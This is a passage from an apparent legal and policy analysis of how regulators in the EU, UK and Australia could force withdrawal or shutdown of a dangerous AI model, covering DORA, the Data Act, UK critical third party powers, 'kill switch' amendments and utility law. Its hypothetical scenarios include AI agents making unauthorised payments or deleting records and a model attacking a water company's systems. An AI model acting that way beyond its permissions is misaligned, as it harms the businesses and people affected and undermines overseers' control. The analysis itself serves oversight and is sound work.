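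A transition period follows, normally of up to 30 days. According to the law firm Michalsons, a provider that cannot meet that limit for technical reasons must explain why within 14 working days and propose another period of no more than seven months. A customer could therefore wait up to nine months from giving notice to completing the move, and could also extend the transition once for its own purposes.

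The old provider must supply information, documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that it does not have to rebuild the service on the new provider's infrastructure. The customer and the new provider do that work, which is usually the slow part of switching.

From 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for switching, according to Deloitte Legal's *Cloud switching EU Data Act*. They can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. They can also charge for moving data out when a customer uses two clouds side by side, as Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025) explains. These rules are poorly suited to emergency withdrawal, because only a customer that has kept a second cloud running could leave a dangerous provider within hours, and the Data Act saves that customer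 less money than one that makes a single, slow and orderly move.

The following table sets the time limits in these laws beside each other.

| Step | Time the law allows |
|---|---|
| EU firms report on their technology contracts | At least yearly |
| Lead Overseer issues recommendations after an inspection | Up to 3 months |
| Provider accepts them or explains its refusal | 60 days |
| Notice before switching cloud under the Data Act | Up to 2 months |
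| Transition to the new cloud | 30 days, or up to 7 months |
| UK critical third party completes its first map and incident playbook | 12 months from designation |

These deadlines are maximums, and people can move faster in a crisis. They also serve different purposes, so adding them up would be misleading. But most of them are for routine supervision, and a bank that met every one could still be unready to withdraw at a few days' notice. The argument for the regimes has to be that this routine work prepares for an emergency decision. That seems right for mapping and exit plans, provided someone tests the plans at the speed an emergency would require.

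### Changing the model

Replacing an AI model can be much quicker than replacing a cloud provider. Many firms send their requests through a gateway, which is software that sits between their applications and the models. An engineer can redirect requests to a different developer's model by changing the gateway's settings, and the change takes effect in seconds.

Switching models is difficult because the new one may answer differently. Developers adjust their prompts, the written instructions that accompany each request, until a particular model gives good results. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, without changing the meaning. One model's accuracy on a task shifted by as much as 76 percentage points. They also found that how well a format worked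 on one model was only weakly related to how well it worked on another. The models in that study are three years old and far weaker than today's, which probably cope better with formatting, so the 76-point figure is no guide to what a bank would see now. The second finding is more likely to still hold, at least for long prompts that a team has refined over months on one model.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, are harder to replace. An agent that processes insurance claims might search a database, fill in a form and authorise a payment. Its designers have set its permissions according to how far they have learned to trust the underlying model. A replacement model might call the wrong tool, or stop for approval at every step and bring claims processing to a halt. The worst case is that it makes payments the old model would have held back, because staff may not notice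 for days.

A bank therefore has to distinguish how fast it can reroute requests to a new model from how fast it can trust the results. It may be able to trust loan summaries within a day or two, since a person reads them anyway. For fraud screening, the bank would want to run the new model on past transactions and compare its alerts with the old model's, which could take weeks if it started from nothing. It can do most of this work in advance by keeping a second model approved for each important task, with its own prompts, and sending it a small share of real requests so that staff notice when it drifts. The bank would pay for this every month and might never need it. DORA's requirement to test exit plans could cover such a trial, but the law does not specifically require a firm to run the task on a rival model.

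Supervisors could ask an AI developer's customers to send a day's worth of old requests to a second model. This trial would be much cheaper and less risky than moving a bank's core systems to another cloud as an experiment, and it would give the supervisor an error rate, where an exit plan offers only an assurance. A designated AI developer's Lead Overseer could not order its customers to run the trial, but the customers' own supervisors already have authority over their exit plans. Supervising the customers may therefore do more here to make withdrawal feasible than designating the provider.

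### When everyone leaves at once

Each bank writes its own exit plan, naming an alternative provider that it can reasonably assume has room for one more bank. But hundreds of plans might name the same two or three alternatives. If a supervisor told every bank to drop the same provider in the same week, those alternatives might not have room for them all, and the plans might fail even if each would have worked on its own.

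Suppose a market handles 100 million AI requests a day. One developer's models answer 40 million of them, and its rivals answer the other 60 million but have capacity for 75 million. If the developer's models all disappear overnight, the rivals can take on only 15 million more requests, and the remaining 25 million go unanswered until someone adds computing power. A bank that had perfectly tested its switch to another provider could still have to wait for capacity, and so could hospitals and power companies, which do not file registers under DORA.

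The shortage would be smaller if only financial firms had to leave, since they probably make a minor share of all requests. Rivals could also serve banks before chatbot users. The chips that ran a withdrawn model would still be usable. The developer could load an older, safer model onto them, or a cloud operator could use them for a competitor's model, perhaps within days. Withdrawing an entire cloud is much worse because the chips, the storage and the customers' data would all become unavailable together. The crowding objection is therefore weaker against removing one model than against removing a cloud, although the rival models that customers moved to might have the same flaw.

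Supervisors are in a better position than any bank to see whether many firms plan to move to the same alternatives. The registers have a field in which firms name the alternatives they have identified, and the ESAs' Oversight Forum must assess dependencies across the sector. For each important provider, the Forum could count how many firms name each alternative and compare that demand with what the alternative could supply. DORA does not expressly require it to do so. Without that comparison, a supervisor deciding whether to order a withdrawal would know how many firms had a plan to leave, but not how many could leave in the same week.

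## Last-resort powers to make financial firms stop using a provider

A bank with an exit plan still has little reason to drop an AI model that works well, even if the model endangers people elsewhere, so a regulator may have to order the bank to stop using it. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can order firms to suspend or end their use of a designated provider after milder measures have failed. *EU regulators designate critical ICT third party providers under DORA*, by the law firm TLT, describes this last-resort power as perhaps the most significant effect of designation.

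### The EU procedure under Article 42

Article 42 of DORA, available on EUR-Lex, applies once the Lead Overseer has issued a recommendation. The Lead Overseer might recommend that a cloud company install a security patch, change contract terms that would let one fault spread through the financial sector, or avoid a risky subcontractor outside the EU. Before issuing a recommendation, it must consult the Oversight Forum and give the provider 30 days to comment. It then immediately sends the recommendation to the provider and to the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers.

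The provider then has 60 days to reply. If it doesn't reply, or replies inadequately, the Lead Overseer normally names it publicly, unless doing so could seriously endanger financial markets or do disproportionate damage to those involved. That exception is most likely to apply when many banks depend on the provider, so the Lead Overseer may have to withhold the name in the most important cases.

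If a national authority thinks a financial firm that uses the provider has not done enough about the risks in the recommendation, it warns the firm that the authority may take a decision within 60 days unless the firm makes suitable contractual arrangements. The wording does not make clear whether the firm is entitled to the full 60 days or the authority may act sooner.

After that warning, the authority may order the firm to suspend its use of all or part of the service until the risks are dealt with. If necessary, it may order the firm to end all or part of the contract. PwC Legal describes the possible orders as suspending, phasing out or terminating arrangements for specific services or functions. An authority could therefore make a bank stop using one AI model on Amazon's cloud while letting it keep its files and logins there.

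Before deciding, the authority must consider the type and size of the risk that the provider has left unaddressed. It must also consider how serious the provider's non-compliance is, with regard to:

- its gravity and how long it has lasted;
- whether it has exposed serious weaknesses in the provider's procedures, management or controls;
- whether it made a financial crime possible;
- whether it was intentional or negligent;
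- whether suspension or termination would endanger the continuity of the customer's business, despite the customer's efforts to avoid disruption;
- the opinion of the authority that supervises the provider's cybersecurity, if the financial authority has asked for one.

Most of these factors concern the provider's conduct. Only the fifth is about the harm that stopping would cause, and it covers only the customer's own business. An authority need not consider whether the service endangers people outside the financial sector who have no connection with it.

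The authority must also give firms the time they need to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans, and DORA sets no maximum. A bank might need a few days to replace a model through its gateway, but it could need many months to leave an entire cloud. A firm can appeal against the order, and national law presumably determines whether it must obey in the meantime.

### Who gives the order and who must obey it

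The power to give the order belongs to the authority that supervises the financial firm, not to the Lead Overseer. That authority is the European Central Bank for banks that EU law classes as significant, and a national authority for smaller banks, insurers, payment companies and exchanges. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) wrongly attributes the power to the ESAs.

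A provider's customers may therefore get different orders in different countries. The Spanish authority could make an insurer leave a service that an Irish insurer goes on using. Authorities need the Lead Overseer's agreement, which should limit such differences. The Lead Overseer can also send the authorities a non-binding, non-public opinion if a provider's refusal may harm many firms and the authorities' own warnings have not led to a consistent response. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guidelines on DORA oversight cooperation* (2024) divide the tasks between the European and national bodies and cover the information they must exchange to follow up a recommendation.

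An Article 42 order binds the customer, not the provider. The provider must cooperate with the firms that are leaving, but it doesn't have to switch anything off. If every authority in the EU ordered every bank to stop using a model, hospitals, power companies and anyone else with an account could still use it.

The order also applies only to services from designated providers. An authority could therefore use Article 42 to make a bank stop using a Claude model it rents through Amazon, but not the same model bought directly from Anthropic, which was not on the first EU list.

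### What the UK regulators can do

UK regulators can give orders to the provider itself. Under section 312N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Bank of England, the PRA or the FCA may direct a critical third party to do something or refrain from doing it. The regulator only has to consider the direction necessary or expedient for one of its objectives. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) lists these objectives, including financial stability for the Bank, the safety and soundness of firms for the PRA, and consumer protection for the FCA.

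Normally the regulator gives the provider notice of a proposed direction and considers its objections. In an emergency it can make the direction take effect immediately, if it reasonably considers this necessary. The provider can still object or refer the matter to a tribunal, but only after the direction has taken effect. Even in an emergency, the regulator must first consult the other two regulators. The Act sets no minimum period for this consultation, so a phone call would presumably be enough.

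A direction can also protect a provider that wants to obey it. If a regulator gives the direction to reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the UK financial system, customers can't recover damages for what the provider does to comply, unless the provider acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. A cloud company that wanted to remove a dangerous model but feared breach-of-contract claims from banks might ask for a direction. The immunity might not stop customers from suing in other countries.

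If a provider breaks the regulators' rules or ignores a direction, a regulator can censure it by publishing a statement that it broke the rules. Under section 312R, a regulator can also prohibit the provider from serving UK financial firms, prohibit the firms from using it, or attach conditions to either. The regulator can treat services and firms differently, for example by barring new customers while letting existing ones stay. The FCA's policy on these sanctions, *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024), has applied since 1 January 2025.

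Unlike DORA, the part of the Act on critical third parties contains no power to fine the provider. But the regulators can ordinarily fine a bank that ignores a prohibition, because the bank has broken a requirement under the Act.

Before it prohibits anything, a regulator must be satisfied that the prohibition will not threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. But the Treasury designates a company only if it thinks a failure of the company's services could threaten either. An overnight ban on everything a critical third party does for British banks would therefore be almost impossible to justify. A regulator could more easily justify a ban on a single model, or a wider ban that gave banks enough time to leave. In the EU, an authority weighs the danger to a firm's business as one factor among several, so it could in principle accept some danger.

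The British restriction applies to prohibitions but not directions, so a regulator could direct a cloud company to stop hosting a model for banks even if this would cause some disruption, as long as the regulator considered the direction necessary or expedient for one of its objectives.

### A timeline from 1 March 2027

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 supervisors discover that a model on a designated cloud is making unauthorised payments at several banks. The cloud company refuses to remove the model and takes all the time the law allows for its replies. The supervisors take each available step on the earliest possible day.

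| Date | EU, under Article 42 | UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The Lead Overseer consults the Oversight Forum and invites the provider's comments | A regulator consults the other two and directs the provider to stop offering the model to UK financial firms, with immediate effect |
| 2 March | The provider's 30 days are running | If the provider disobeys, the regulator warns it and the banks that it proposes a prohibition |
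| 16 March | The provider's 30 days are still running | Time for replies to the warning ends, and the regulator can decide on a prohibition |
| 31 March | The Lead Overseer issues the recommendation, and national authorities warn the banks | |
| 30 May | The provider's 60 days end, and authorities can order banks to suspend use | |
| 29 July | Authorities can order banks to suspend use if they waited for the provider's answer before warning them | |
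| Later | Banks get the transition time they need | |

The British prohibition dates are based on the assumption that the Act's general rules on warning notices apply. Those rules give the recipient at least 14 days to reply. A reference to the tribunal could delay a prohibition much longer. The direction is the only measure in the table that could take effect on the day of the discovery.

The EU date of 30 May is probably too early. It assumes that an authority could conclude on 31 March that a bank had failed to manage a risk it had learned about that morning, which is unlikely, and that the bank's 60 days run at the same time as the provider's. Even so, the date falls 90 days after the discovery. By then the banks would surely have stopped the payments themselves, either by switching the model off or by taking away its access to accounts.

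The EU procedure could go faster if the provider replied early. But a provider that wants to help can remove the model itself, so the procedure is slowest against the uncooperative providers it exists for. Most of the waiting could also be over before the emergency began if an earlier recommendation had already covered the problem. A general recommendation, for example that a cloud company give customers a way to disable agents quickly, could be in place in advance, but one about a dangerous behaviour that nobody had yet seen could not.

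Authorities may have a quicker route outside Article 42. Article 50 of DORA requires that national authorities have the power to make a firm stop any practice they consider contrary to the regulation. A bank that lets a model make payments the bank cannot control is probably breaching its duty to manage technology risk, and an authority could order the bank to stop without waiting for a recommendation to the provider.

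Article 50 applies to a bank's use of any supplier, including an AI developer that the ESAs have not designated. If the provider is designated, the authority may first need the Lead Overseer's agreement, and the bank could argue that the authority must follow each step of Article 42. Designation could slow a withdrawal in this way, but it is hard to say by how much, because the Lead Overseer could agree within an hour.

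A supervisor would probably phone the bank before using any of these powers. Banks rarely want to defy the authority that licenses them, and the law doesn't prevent them from turning off a model voluntarily. Formal powers matter most when a bank thinks the supervisor is wrong, or when it would lose business to rivals that kept using the model.

### Would a dangerous model count?

DORA defines ICT risk broadly, as any reasonably identifiable circumstance in the use of network and information systems that could compromise the security of those systems, of operations and processes, or of services, by causing harm in the digital or physical world. The definition does not require a breakdown or an attack, so an AI agent that deleted records or moved money without permission would easily fit it, even if the software were running exactly as its developer built it.

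The Lead Overseer has the narrower task of assessing how a provider manages the ICT risk it may pose to financial firms. If a model gives a stranger instructions for sabotaging a water plant, that poses no obvious ICT risk to a bank that uses the model to summarise loans. The Lead Overseer would therefore have trouble justifying a recommendation about it, and an Article 42 order requires a recommendation first.

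The authority acts against a bank on the ground that the bank has failed to deal with the risk, so even a model that endangers banks might not lead to an order if the banks handle it well. A bank that has an employee check every payment the model proposes could reasonably say it has dealt with the risk, but the same model could go on causing damage at companies with fewer staff.

A model that helps criminals break into banks clearly creates a technology risk for financial firms, so a recommendation might be possible. But if an authority ordered banks to stop using it, the criminals would keep their access, and the banks might lose a tool they were using to find their own weaknesses. Reducing the risk would require restricting the model for other customers, and Article 42 gives no authority the power to do that.

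British regulators' rules for critical third parties must concern the services that those companies provide to financial firms, but the power of direction in section 312N has no such limit. On a literal reading, the Bank of England could perhaps direct a cloud company to stop hosting a dangerous model for all its customers in order to protect financial stability. A regulator could support such a direction by citing the July 2026 conclusion of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, reported by HSF Kramer, that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the cyber and operational risks to financial stability.

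Using these powers to withdraw a dangerous model would still stretch a law meant for something else. The FCA describes oversight as limited to the resilience of the services that providers supply to UK financial firms. The three regulators' shared objective concerns the failure or disruption of those services, and a dangerous model may be working without interruption. A cloud company told by a financial regulator to remove a model from British hospitals and shops would very likely challenge the direction. If the danger were unrelated to finance, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, the regulator would have a weak case.

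In all these examples, prohibitions are harder to use than directions because the provider must first have broken a requirement. Hosting a model that turns out to be dangerous does not in itself break one. But a regulator could give a direction, then prohibit the service only if the provider disobeyed.

### No known use so far

No authority appears to have used either last-resort power, and authorities have only recently been able to. The ESAs named the first providers on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Katten. British regulators had no critical third parties to direct until 13 July 2026.

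An EU order to suspend a service might not become public. The authority must notify the other supervisors, but DORA's duty to publish applies to penalties, and such an order may not count as one. A supervisor could also get what it wants with a private warning. In the UK, a regulator imposes a prohibition by publishing a notice, so one would be hard to miss. It gives a direction to the provider in writing, and the part of the Act on critical third parties doesn't require it to publish the direction. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence that no British prohibition has been issued than that the other powers haven't been used. After only a few months, it is weak evidence of how willing the regulators are to act.

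### Powers that may be too costly to use

Supporters of a last-resort power can argue that it works even if nobody uses it. Suppose a cloud company would lose €1 billion in profit if supervisors ordered EU banks to leave, and complying with a recommendation would cost it €20 million. If it cares only about money, it should comply whenever it thinks the chance of an order is above 2%. DORA uses the same logic for inspections. When a provider refuses to let inspectors in, the Lead Overseer must warn it that supervisors may make its financial customers end their contracts.

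However, the chance of such an order may be close to zero, and then the size of the loss makes no difference. A supervisor that orders banks off a major cloud takes responsibility for every payment that fails as a result, and the provider knows this. The EU also designates only suppliers that a substantial share of some category of financial firms could not easily leave, so the threat is least believable against the companies it covers.

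Designation could weaken the threat further. TLT expects that some providers may resist customers' demands for audit rights or exit terms by arguing that regulators already monitor them. If banks gave in, leaving would become harder, and an order to leave would do more damage. Banks may also become less vigilant once regulators are watching the provider, although both regimes keep banks fully responsible for their own arrangements.

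Partial orders answer some of this criticism. A supervisor could plausibly tell banks to stop using one model on a cloud where they can choose among several others. But the provider would lose much less than from a full order. If the model brought in €30 million in profit from EU banks, the company in the example would spend €20 million to avoid an order only if it thought the order was more than 67% likely. A threat that a supervisor would carry out may be too small to change a large company's behaviour, at least if the company ignores the damage to its reputation.

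The sceptics are probably right about whole clouds, since it is hard to imagine a supervisor ordering firms to stop using one except in a catastrophe. Their case is weaker for single services, especially AI models, as long as banks can replace those more easily than clouds.

Even a believable threat to use these powers takes months or years to work. It might persuade a cloud company to build a switch that turns off one model for all its financial customers, which would be very useful in an emergency. But it can't make a company fix a fault it doesn't know about, and a model's dangerous behaviour may surprise the developer as well as the regulator.

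The British direction depends less on deterrence, because the regulator risks less by using it. It can cover one service for a fixed period, and the regulator can revoke it at any time by written notice. An EU suspension is also temporary, but it lasts until the risks in the recommendation are addressed. A regulator that can reverse its decision the next morning has less to fear from a false alarm, so it is more believable that it would act on early, uncertain evidence. But the Bank of England describes the regulators' approach as pragmatic and flexible and undertakes to minimise burdens on providers, so the regulators may still hesitate to turn off a working service on a few hours' evidence.

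## Laws that let governments give orders to the provider itself

When an EU supervisor orders a bank to stop using a model, the cloud provider can keep hosting it for other customers. Some laws outside finance let a government give orders to the provider itself. Australia has such a law, the UK is passing one, and the EU's main cybersecurity directive contains a weaker version.

All three laws are mainly meant to protect infrastructure from attack and keep it working, so it isn't obvious that a minister could use them to turn something off. Suppose a data centre has working power and cooling and no intruder in its systems, but one of its customers runs a dangerous model there. This could be a "hacking model", whose agents are breaking into a water company's control systems, or a "weapons model", which attacks nobody's computers but tells anyone who asks how to make a biological weapon.

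### Australia's government assistance measures

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 at first applied only to electricity, gas, water and ports. In December 2021, Parliament extended it to other sectors, including data and the cloud, under a plan described on AustLII. Broadly, the Act treats a commercial data centre or cloud service as critical if it mainly serves governments, or handles important data for the operators of other critical infrastructure. A data centre that only ran chatbots for private customers might therefore not count as a critical asset, although it would still belong to a sector the Act covers.

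The Act's strongest powers are its "government assistance" measures. The home affairs minister must authorise them personally. A serious incident must have happened, be under way or be imminent, and it must affect a critical asset. It must also put Australia's stability, defence or national security at serious risk. According to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government assistance*, the government can use the measures only if no other regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively. They increase in severity:

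| Measure | What the government can do | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering direction | Make the company answer questions about the incident | The answers must be necessary for deciding whether to use the other powers |
| Action direction | Order the company to do something, or to refrain from doing it | The company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident itself |
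| Intervention request | Send in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, to work on the company's computers | An action direction would not be effective |

The minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister before authorising an intervention, as the law firm Lander & Rogers explains. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can issue another if the incident continues. The minister normally has to consult the company before issuing an action direction or authorising an intervention, but can skip this if the delay would defeat the purpose. Someone who disobeys an action direction can go to prison for up to two years.

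These powers can compel a shutdown. The ASD may delete programs on a computer, change how it functions or disconnect it from a network, and nothing in the logic of an action direction prevents the government from ordering the company to do the same. The purpose clause, in the version published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2018), also leaves room for such an order, because "managing risks to national security relating to critical infrastructure" could include managing a risk that the infrastructure itself creates. A clause limited to keeping services running would be a much weaker basis for an order to stop one.

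The Australian government could probably shut down the hacking model. The break-in at the water company is a cyber incident that affects a critical asset. The Act lets the minister direct the operator of a different asset in a covered sector, so an order could go to the data centre the attack comes from. If the data centre's owner disconnected the customer as soon as the government called, the government would not need an order and would have no legal basis for one.

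The weapons model is a harder case because it has not caused an incident at any critical asset. The amending Act in the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), in its schedule on managing the consequences of incidents, extended the powers to give directions beyond cyber incidents to other hazards. But the powers still require an incident that affects critical infrastructure. An epidemic that kept power station staff at home might qualify, but by then it would be far too late to withdraw the model.

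An older power in section 32 might fill the gap. Under the text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, if there is a risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security" in connection with a critical asset, the minister may order its operator "to do, or refrain from doing" something. The power does not require an incident, but the minister must first try to negotiate and must have an adverse assessment of the company from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. Security here centres on threats such as espionage, sabotage and politically motivated violence. An adverse assessment would therefore be an awkward fit for a data centre that rents machines to an AI developer in good faith, even if the developer's model is very harmful.

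No action direction or intervention seems to have become public. The government must report each use of the measures to Parliament's intelligence and security committee, but the Act does not require it to publish the report. Lander & Rogers point out that companies cannot challenge the measures under the statute that normally governs judicial review of federal decisions. Companies can still go to court under the constitution, but probably not before the machines have been shut down.

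### What critical status gives British data centres

The British government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024. It did this by announcement, because no statute governs the list. Operators got a team of officials to watch for threats, priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and better coordination with the emergency services in a crisis. The announcement imposed no new duties on operators and gave ministers no new powers over them, so ministers' legal authority to shut down a data centre did not change. The status may help developers argue for planning permission, and it gives officials a reason to know whom to contact.

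The government offered data centres more help in the Data Centre Covenant, a policy published on 28 October 2026. According to the Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), data centres that ministers judge "strategic" can move to the front of the queue for grid power in return for meeting five tests, on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. The security test includes supplying secure computing to the health service and other public bodies, sharing information with the government, and exceeding the basic cybersecurity standards.

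None of the Covenant's five tests covers the ability to isolate or switch off a customer's model on request. The government could easily add such a requirement, since it is still settling the details and companies badly want the grid connections. As it stands, the Covenant makes shutdown harder in one respect, because unplugging a data centre is much less attractive when it runs hospital systems alongside a dangerous model.

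### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will place legal duties on data centres by updating the 2018 regulations on the security of network and information systems. It brings data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) under the regulations. It also lets regulators designate suppliers as critical to their sector, separately from the Treasury's list for finance. A minister outlined these changes in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) describes a new reporting regime with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours after an incident.

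These provisions cover supervision. A separate power in the Bill lets ministers give directions to regulated companies for reasons of national security. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill set a maximum penalty for disobeying a direction of £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers' default position is to lay copies of directions before Parliament, according to a letter that an MP read out in committee (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An order to switch off a model would therefore normally become public, unless ministers thought that publishing it would harm national security.

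The Bill has no single purpose clause, but the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says it will increase the country's defences against cyber attacks and protect services such as electricity, water and the NHS. Stopping the hacking model would serve this purpose well because the model is attacking a water company. Ministers could direct the company to protect itself, and could perhaps direct the data centre to disconnect the customer. The second direction depends on whether ministers can require one regulated company to deal with a threat to another's systems. A court might well accept that they can when people's water is at stake.

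Ministers' power to act against the weapons model is much less clear, because its danger is unrelated to network security. The Bill originally tied directions to an actual or threatened compromise of a network. In August 2026 the government proposed new wording for the Bill's overview, which describes directions as available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). A model that helps people make biological weapons is surely such a risk. But the overview only summarises powers that other clauses create, and those clauses could still limit directions to cybersecurity risks.

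The Commons finished with the Bill on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee finished scrutinising it on 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords were due to consider further amendments in late October. Press coverage in November, such as ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, still treated it as a bill.

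One of the late changes could extend the Bill to AI developers. On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that a specialist team would be set up for major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". A week later the government tabled a new clause. Smith (2026) opposes the clause in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and interprets it as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. The Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

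Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause more mildly, as a way to help the government learn how AI causes cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Consultation and secondary legislation would follow. On either description, the clause would give the government a power to find out that a model is dangerous. That would be valuable, because a government must know about a danger before it can order an emergency withdrawal, but it falls short of a power to turn the model off.

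### The British "kill switch" proposals

Some parliamentarians, including the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted the Bill to include an explicit shutdown power. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have let regulations give the government power to "direct the shutdown" of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as AI that poses a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. That description would cover both the weapons model and the hacking model.

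The Commons never voted on Sobel's amendment. Three others went to a vote on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a similar proposal in the Lords, arguing that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true, but how much it matters depends on where the model runs. If a British hospital uses a model hosted in Virginia, an order to a data centre in Slough would not affect it. If someone is using a model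 in Slough for hacking, the order would stop that copy and they would have to find machines elsewhere, which may be very valuable if the model is in the middle of attacking a water company.

At the moment the government's side of this argument is stronger in practice, because Britain relies very heavily on data centres abroad. But the government also wants the UK to have 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centres today. A domestic shutdown power could reach more computing as that capacity is built.

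An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot objects on different grounds in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. He argues that large organisations run thousands of models and connected services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. He would prefer companies to know exactly what each agent can reach and be able to revoke its access. His argument is strong against closing a data centre but weak against Sobel's narrower option of closing a single AI system. He also assumes that the organisation wants to stop the agent, which may not be true.

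Britain already has a cruder power. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security, and these could presumably order a data centre to disconnect a customer. The threat must be urgent and existing laws must be inadequate. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials may hesitate to use it over a model whose danger is disputed. A dedicated power would probably be quicker to use, because officials could write and rehearse the procedure beforehand.

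Sobel has since taken a different approach, introducing a private member's bill in September that would ban systems able to neutralise or get round the human authorities responsible for them, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Because the bill concerns which systems may exist, it would do little about an ordinary model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

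### Cloud companies under the EU's NIS2 Directive

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for companies in 18 sectors, and its annex puts cloud and data centre providers under "digital infrastructure". Large providers are "essential entities", the more strictly supervised of the directive's two classes. They qualify by size and sector, so no authority has to name them individually. The directive does not list AI developers, although a developer that sells access to a hosted model might count as a cloud provider.

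National authorities can inspect essential entities, give them binding instructions and order them to stop conduct that breaks the directive. If these measures fail, the authority sets a deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can use the two strongest measures in Article 32. The first is to suspend a certification or authorisation for some or all of the company's services, or ask the responsible body or court to do so. The second is to ask a court or other competent body to temporarily bar the chief executive from managing the company. Both measures end as soon as the company fixes the problem.

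Suspending an authorisation could shut down a company that needs a licence to operate, but cloud companies generally don't need one in the EU. They may have a security certificate that public bodies look for when they buy. A company that lost its certificate would lose sales, but its computers would keep running. The ban on the chief executive puts real pressure on a company that refuses to fix its security, but it doesn't shut anything down either.

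The directive's purpose is a high common level of cybersecurity, and it defines security as the ability of systems to protect data and services from being compromised. The healthy data centre meets that standard even while it hosts the weapons model, so an authority would have no breach to order it to stop. An authority would have slightly stronger grounds to act against the hacking model, because companies must also limit the effect of incidents on other services. It could argue that a data centre which knowingly leaves an attacker connected is breaching this duty, and order it to cut the customer off. The police might be able to stop the model sooner, since they can seize servers in a criminal investigation.

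The authority also has to be in the right country, which for a cloud company is mainly the member state where it has its main establishment in the EU. If the hacking model runs in a data centre near Paris and the provider's European headquarters is in Dublin, the French authority generally has to ask the Irish one for help, or wait for a request from it, before taking enforcement measures.

France has still not finished putting the directive into national law, more than two years after the deadline. The National Assembly passed its bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, and a joint committee with the Senate still has to meet, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). Essential entities would face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill may do more for emergency withdrawal through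 the duties it places on customers. It makes supply-chain security an explicit duty, which includes dealing with technological lock-in and making sure that an organisation can reverse its use of critical software. A hospital that took this duty seriously could drop the weapons model by itself.

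## Duties to keep serving and permission to stop

Older laws on railways, telephones, gas and electricity limit when a company can stop a service, because legislators worried about customers who had no alternative. Some scholars want to regulate AI and cloud companies in a similar way. If a legislature copied these laws unchanged, a developer that found its own model dangerous might need permission to withdraw it.

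### The obligation to serve and permission to leave

An obligation to serve is the legal duty of a utility or carrier to supply everyone who reasonably asks. English courts imposed it on innkeepers and ferrymen, and American states later imposed it on power and telephone companies. Discontinuance approval is the permission a regulated provider must get before it stops a service.

Regulators usually need both a duty to keep serving and a rule that a company must get permission to stop. Suppose a regulator makes a telephone company connect remote farms at the price it charges in town, and the company loses money on every farm. If it could stop without permission, it would drop the farms and keep serving the town.

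An obligation to serve could make it harder for an AI developer to suspend a customer it suspects of planning an attack. A requirement to get approval before ending a service could delay the withdrawal of the whole model.

### How a telephone company gets permission to stop

Section 214 of the US Communications Act of 1934 is the most detailed example of a duty to keep serving. Under the official text on govinfo, a carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that this will harm neither the "present nor future public convenience and necessity". The duty covers telephone carriers and sellers of internet calling connected to ordinary phone numbers. The FCC freed mobile carriers from it in 1994, according to a summary in FCC (2016).

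A carrier that wants to stop goes through four steps:

1. It writes to its customers with the date, the areas affected and instructions for objecting. FCC's *Discontinuance of Telecommunications and/or Interconnected VoIP Service* tells companies to do this even if they are bankrupt.
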